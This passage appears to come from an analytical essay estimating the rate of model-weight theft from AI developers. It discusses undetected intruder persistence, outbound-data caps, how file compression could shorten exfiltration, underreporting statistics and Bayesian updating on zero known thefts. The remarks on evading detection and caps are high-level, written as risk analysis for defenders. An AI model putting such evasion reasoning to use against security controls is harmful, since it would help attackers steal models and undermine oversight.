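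Of the effects that would raise the rate, the one with the best evidence is that intruders can stay in a system and come back. In Rodriguez and Harris' interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, lead author of a report on protecting model weights published by RAND, a US research institute, describes the SolarWinds intrusion. A group linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the intruders chose more than 200 for closer attention. They had access for roughly 14 months before anyone caught them. An intruder with that kind of access to an AI developer could copy each new model as it was finished.

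Repeat thefts don't raise the chance of a first one. Suppose that five of 100 developers lose their weights for the first time in a given year, and each thief comes back three times. That makes 20 thefts, or 0.20 per developer, but only 5% of developers lost anything. Putting 0.20 into the formula for the chance of at least one theft gives 18%. Repeats matter when the question is whether an adversary has a developer's latest weights, but not when it is whether he has ever had that developer's weights.

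Intruders who come back also give investigators more chances to discover the copying. If each copying has an independent 20% chance of becoming known, the chance that at least one of four becomes known is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a developer that missed the first copying is likely to miss the next three for the same reason.

A government that expects to stay hidden has less to fear from sanctions or a counter-attack, so it may attempt thefts it would otherwise avoid. But some governments don't worry much about retaliation. Nevo says that for many state hacking groups in Russia and China it is "not that terrible if they get caught". North Korea kept stealing coins after the FBI publicly blamed it for the thefts from Ronin and Bybit.

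A record of visible thefts includes only thieves who were willing to be seen. An engineer who would lose his career and his freedom, or a company that sells to American customers, might steal only if discovery seemed very unlikely. I expect secrecy to matter more to them than to a state hacking group, but nobody seems to have measured this.

A count of coin thefts includes only intrusions that ended with coins moving. Some intruders copy a private key but never use it, or find that the owner has already moved the coins. Theft of weights is complete once they are copied, so the fair comparison may be with all intruders who copied a key. If six intruders copy keys for every five who take coins, the rate to carry over is 0.06 instead of 0.05. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it does not depend on d. The rate also needs a downward adjustment, because most recorded coin thefts exploited faulty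 programs and involved no stolen secret.

A thief who needs to stay hidden has to be cautious and pass up some opportunities. Storm-0558, for example, used its Microsoft key on only 22 organisations, apparently to avoid detection. Kutscher sees a similar split in the break-ins his firm investigated in 2025 between criminals, who aimed for immediate impact, and spies and insiders, who aimed to stay as long as possible.

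This is good evidence that spies restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that they rob fewer firms. Coin thieves also have to hide until they move the coins, and the ones at Binance hid for at least four weeks. Working slowly lowers the yearly rate only if the attackers are short of people. A team that needs nine months per victim instead of three will finish a third as many thefts, but its government could make up the difference by hiring two more teams.

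Copying a large model takes much longer than copying a private key. If the developer has a fixed chance p of catching the thief on each day of copying, a thief who needs T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing. Suppose p is 1% and the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. A 1-terabyte model then takes 100 days to copy, and the thief has a 37% chance of finishing. If he can compress the files to a tenth of their size, he needs ten days and his chance rises to 90%. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time from months to days, which would remove much of the protection that size gives.

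The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed protections against the most capable states, recommends using hardware to enforce a cap on outgoing data, set low enough to prevent the removal of model weights "even if attempts go undetected". The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the data the developer has to send out in normal business. Such a cap would lower λ without changing d.

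The effect of size applies to weights, but not to everything an AI company might lose. Dean compares 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of research secrets and calls the difference a factor of about a million. The factor is actually two billion, which strengthens his point. No cap on outgoing data would stop someone from taking a kilobyte, and an employee could remember it.

The strongest evidence is for repeated access, which mostly affects repeat thefts, and for the difficulty of moving large files, which lowers λ. None of it comes close to supporting a fivefold increase in first thefts. Secrecy is a reason to widen the limits around 0.05, but little reason to raise or lower the figure itself.

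### Why counts alone cannot separate d from λ

A researcher could not work out the true rate of weight thefts from a count of known thefts alone, however good the count was. If thefts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events at a steady rate) with an average of λ per firm-year, and each becomes public with probability d, then known thefts also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of d × λ. Any values of d and λ with the same product therefore fit the count equally well.

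| True rate λ | Chance of becoming public d | Known thefts per firm-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

More data doesn't help. A million firm-years would establish the 0.01 very precisely and still leave all three rows equally consistent with it.

Statisticians know this problem well from other fields. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) credits a 1998 paper by Moreno and Girón with describing it for this model. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the same problem in a related model, where both the true rate and the reporting rate depend on measured characteristics.

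Researchers have found several ways round it, all of which need information from outside the count:

- *Some complete data.* *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that the two rates can't be separated if every observation may be incomplete. The FBI's access to Hive's own list of victims provided something like a complete list for one ransomware gang. Nobody has one for weight theft.
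- *A factor that affects only reporting.* How long a developer keeps its logs might be one, since it affects whether anyone discovers a theft and may not affect whether the theft happens. The 2021 paper warns that this works badly if the factor moves closely with the ones that drive the true rate. Developers that keep logs for years probably also have better security, so log retention may well have this fault.
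- *Repeated reports of one incident.* *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicates to estimate how readily city residents report problems. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the later ones show how often people report it. This needs at least some known incidents. It would also be hard to apply to weight theft, because once one newspaper has the story, everyone else's report depends on it.
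- *Outside estimates of both rates.* The study of campus assaults takes this route, because surveys and other sources give some idea of how common assault is and how often victims report it.

For weight theft, the outside estimates are mostly expert opinion. The most direct estimate of d comes from the same ten participants in Dean's poll, who gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn within a month if a state stole a frontier model's weights in 2027. Dean raised this slightly for his scenario, in which the government does find out in time. Ten people is a small sample, and a government that knows about a theft may keep it secret. If it told the public half the time, d for that first month would be about 0.23.

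Participants at an earlier workshop gave their opinions about λ. Of the 27 who answered, 21 (78%) agreed that a state actor would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. This doesn't mean they put the chance of a theft at 78%, since all 21 might have had 60% in mind.

Other work gives reasons to think hidden thefts are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are. Participants in discussions held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) were concerned that many AI labs have security closer to a start-up's and are open to "undetected compromise". Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND report, which lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. Nevo was confident about the weaker classes, because defenders see tens of thousands of their attacks every year, but spoke of "huge uncertainty"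 about the strongest. Some of the experts his team consulted thought ordinary good practice would stop even top state hackers, a view he rejected outright. He thought it was also an overstatement to say, as other experts did, that no physically possible defence would stop them.

Multiplying separate estimates can also give a rate, without starting from a count of thefts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for AI-assisted attacks by criminals and others. It estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to collect these estimates from experts and combine them by simulation. For weight theft, if four groups each attacked a given developer once every four years, with a 5% chance of success each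 time, the rate would be 4 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.05 thefts per developer per year.

The 5% doesn't need to be divided by d, because it already includes the chance of catching a thief in the act, and whether anyone finds out afterwards doesn't change how many thefts succeeded. It would need correcting only if the experts had based one of their estimates on known cases. The study of AI misuse advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and estimates for weight theft would deserve at least as much caution.

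### What no known thefts in 30 firm-years implies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. This must refer to leading developers, since intruders stole and leaked NovelAI's weights in 2022. The same passage says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so the report evidently doesn't treat the lack of cases as proof of safety.

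A lack of known cases is less reassuring when d is small. Suppose researchers have watched ten developers for three years, or 30 firm-years, and know of no thefts. If the true rate is 0.05 thefts per firm-year and d is 0.2, meaning one theft in five becomes known, the chance of this result is e^(−0.3), or 74%. At the mistaken rate of 0.25 it is 22%. The result is therefore about three times as likely under the lower rate, but it doesn't rule out the higher one.

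To turn this into an estimate of λ, a researcher needs a prior, a description of which rates seemed plausible before looking at the data. A gamma distribution is convenient because updating it takes only addition. With shape 1 and rate 20 firm-years, its mean is 1/20 = 0.05, and it puts 95% of the probability below 0.15. The update adds the number of known thefts to the shape, and d times the firm-years observed to the rate. After no known thefts in 30 firm-years, the new mean is

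1 / (20 + 30d).

| d | Firm-years of perfect observation this is worth | New mean for λ | Chance of at least one hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.020 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.038 | 48% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 60% |

Thirty firm-years without a publicly known theft would cut the estimate by more than half if every theft became public, and would leave it unchanged if none did. If a fifth of thefts become public (d = 0.2), the estimate falls by about a quarter, and there is still nearly a 50% chance that somebody has stolen weights from at least one of the ten developers without the public knowing.

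With d at only 0.2, the answer depends mostly on the prior. Someone who had made the division mistake might start from a mean of 0.25 (shape 1, rate 4) and would end at 1 / (4 + 6) = 0.10, still more than twice the correct figure. A single confirmed theft would change the estimate more than the absence of thefts does. With the original prior, it would raise the mean to 2/26, or 0.077.

In practice nobody knows d either, but the absence of reports is evidence about it. Suppose 0.05 and 0.5 seem equally likely at first. Having no reports is more probable if d is 0.05, so after 30 firm-years without one, that value has a 62% chance of being right. The mean for λ is then 0.040. Using the average d of 0.275 throughout would have given 0.035, which is slightly too low.

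### Thefts that nobody has discovered yet

Some thefts are missing from the record only because they have not been discovered yet. Suppose that, among thefts that will eventually be discovered, the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 days. Each theft that is still undiscovered then has the same chance of being discovered on any given day, and the share discovered within t days is 1 − e^(−t/400).

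| Time since the theft | Share of eventual discoveries made by then |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 3 years | 94% |

If 60% of the thefts that are ever discovered are known after a year, researchers who know of six thefts from a year ago should expect to learn of about ten in the end (6 / 0.6 = 10). This correction leaves out thefts that are never discovered. If only a third of all thefts are ever discovered, then only 20% of all thefts are known after a year.

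Thefts spread over a period are less likely to have been discovered than this suggests, because many are recent. If thefts were spread evenly over the past year, only 34% of those that will eventually be discovered would have been discovered by now. Over the past three years, the figure is 66%. For the ten developers in the earlier example, if 30% of weight thefts eventually became known, d would be about 0.2 (0.3 × 0.66). If several more years passed and no theft from the example's 30 firm-years had become known, d for that period would approach 0.3 and the mean for λ would fall slightly, from 0.038 to 0.034.

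The 400 days is close to the 393-day average that Yoder and colleagues found for BRICKSTORM, and SolarWinds lasted about as long. But Mandiant's median for espionage cases was only 122 days, which in an exponential distribution means an average of 176 days, with 87% of eventual discoveries within a year. The experts in Dean's poll were more optimistic. They gave a 47% chance of discovery within a month, which implies an average of about 47 days if every theft is eventually discovered. An average of 400 days implies only a 7% chance in the first month. The experts may have been counting on American spies to learn of the theft from the thief's side, but most BRICKSTORM victims didn't find out that way.

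A constant daily chance of discovery is also unrealistic. The chance drops when the victim deletes its logs, and jumps when somebody publishes a description of what to look for. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expected many organisations that searched to find that the intruders had been active in their networks for some time (The Stack, *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*). Discoveries of weight theft could come in a similar burst after one developer found a thief and told the others how to look. The burst would then mostly reflect a rise in d, and the thefts themselves might be spread over several earlier years.
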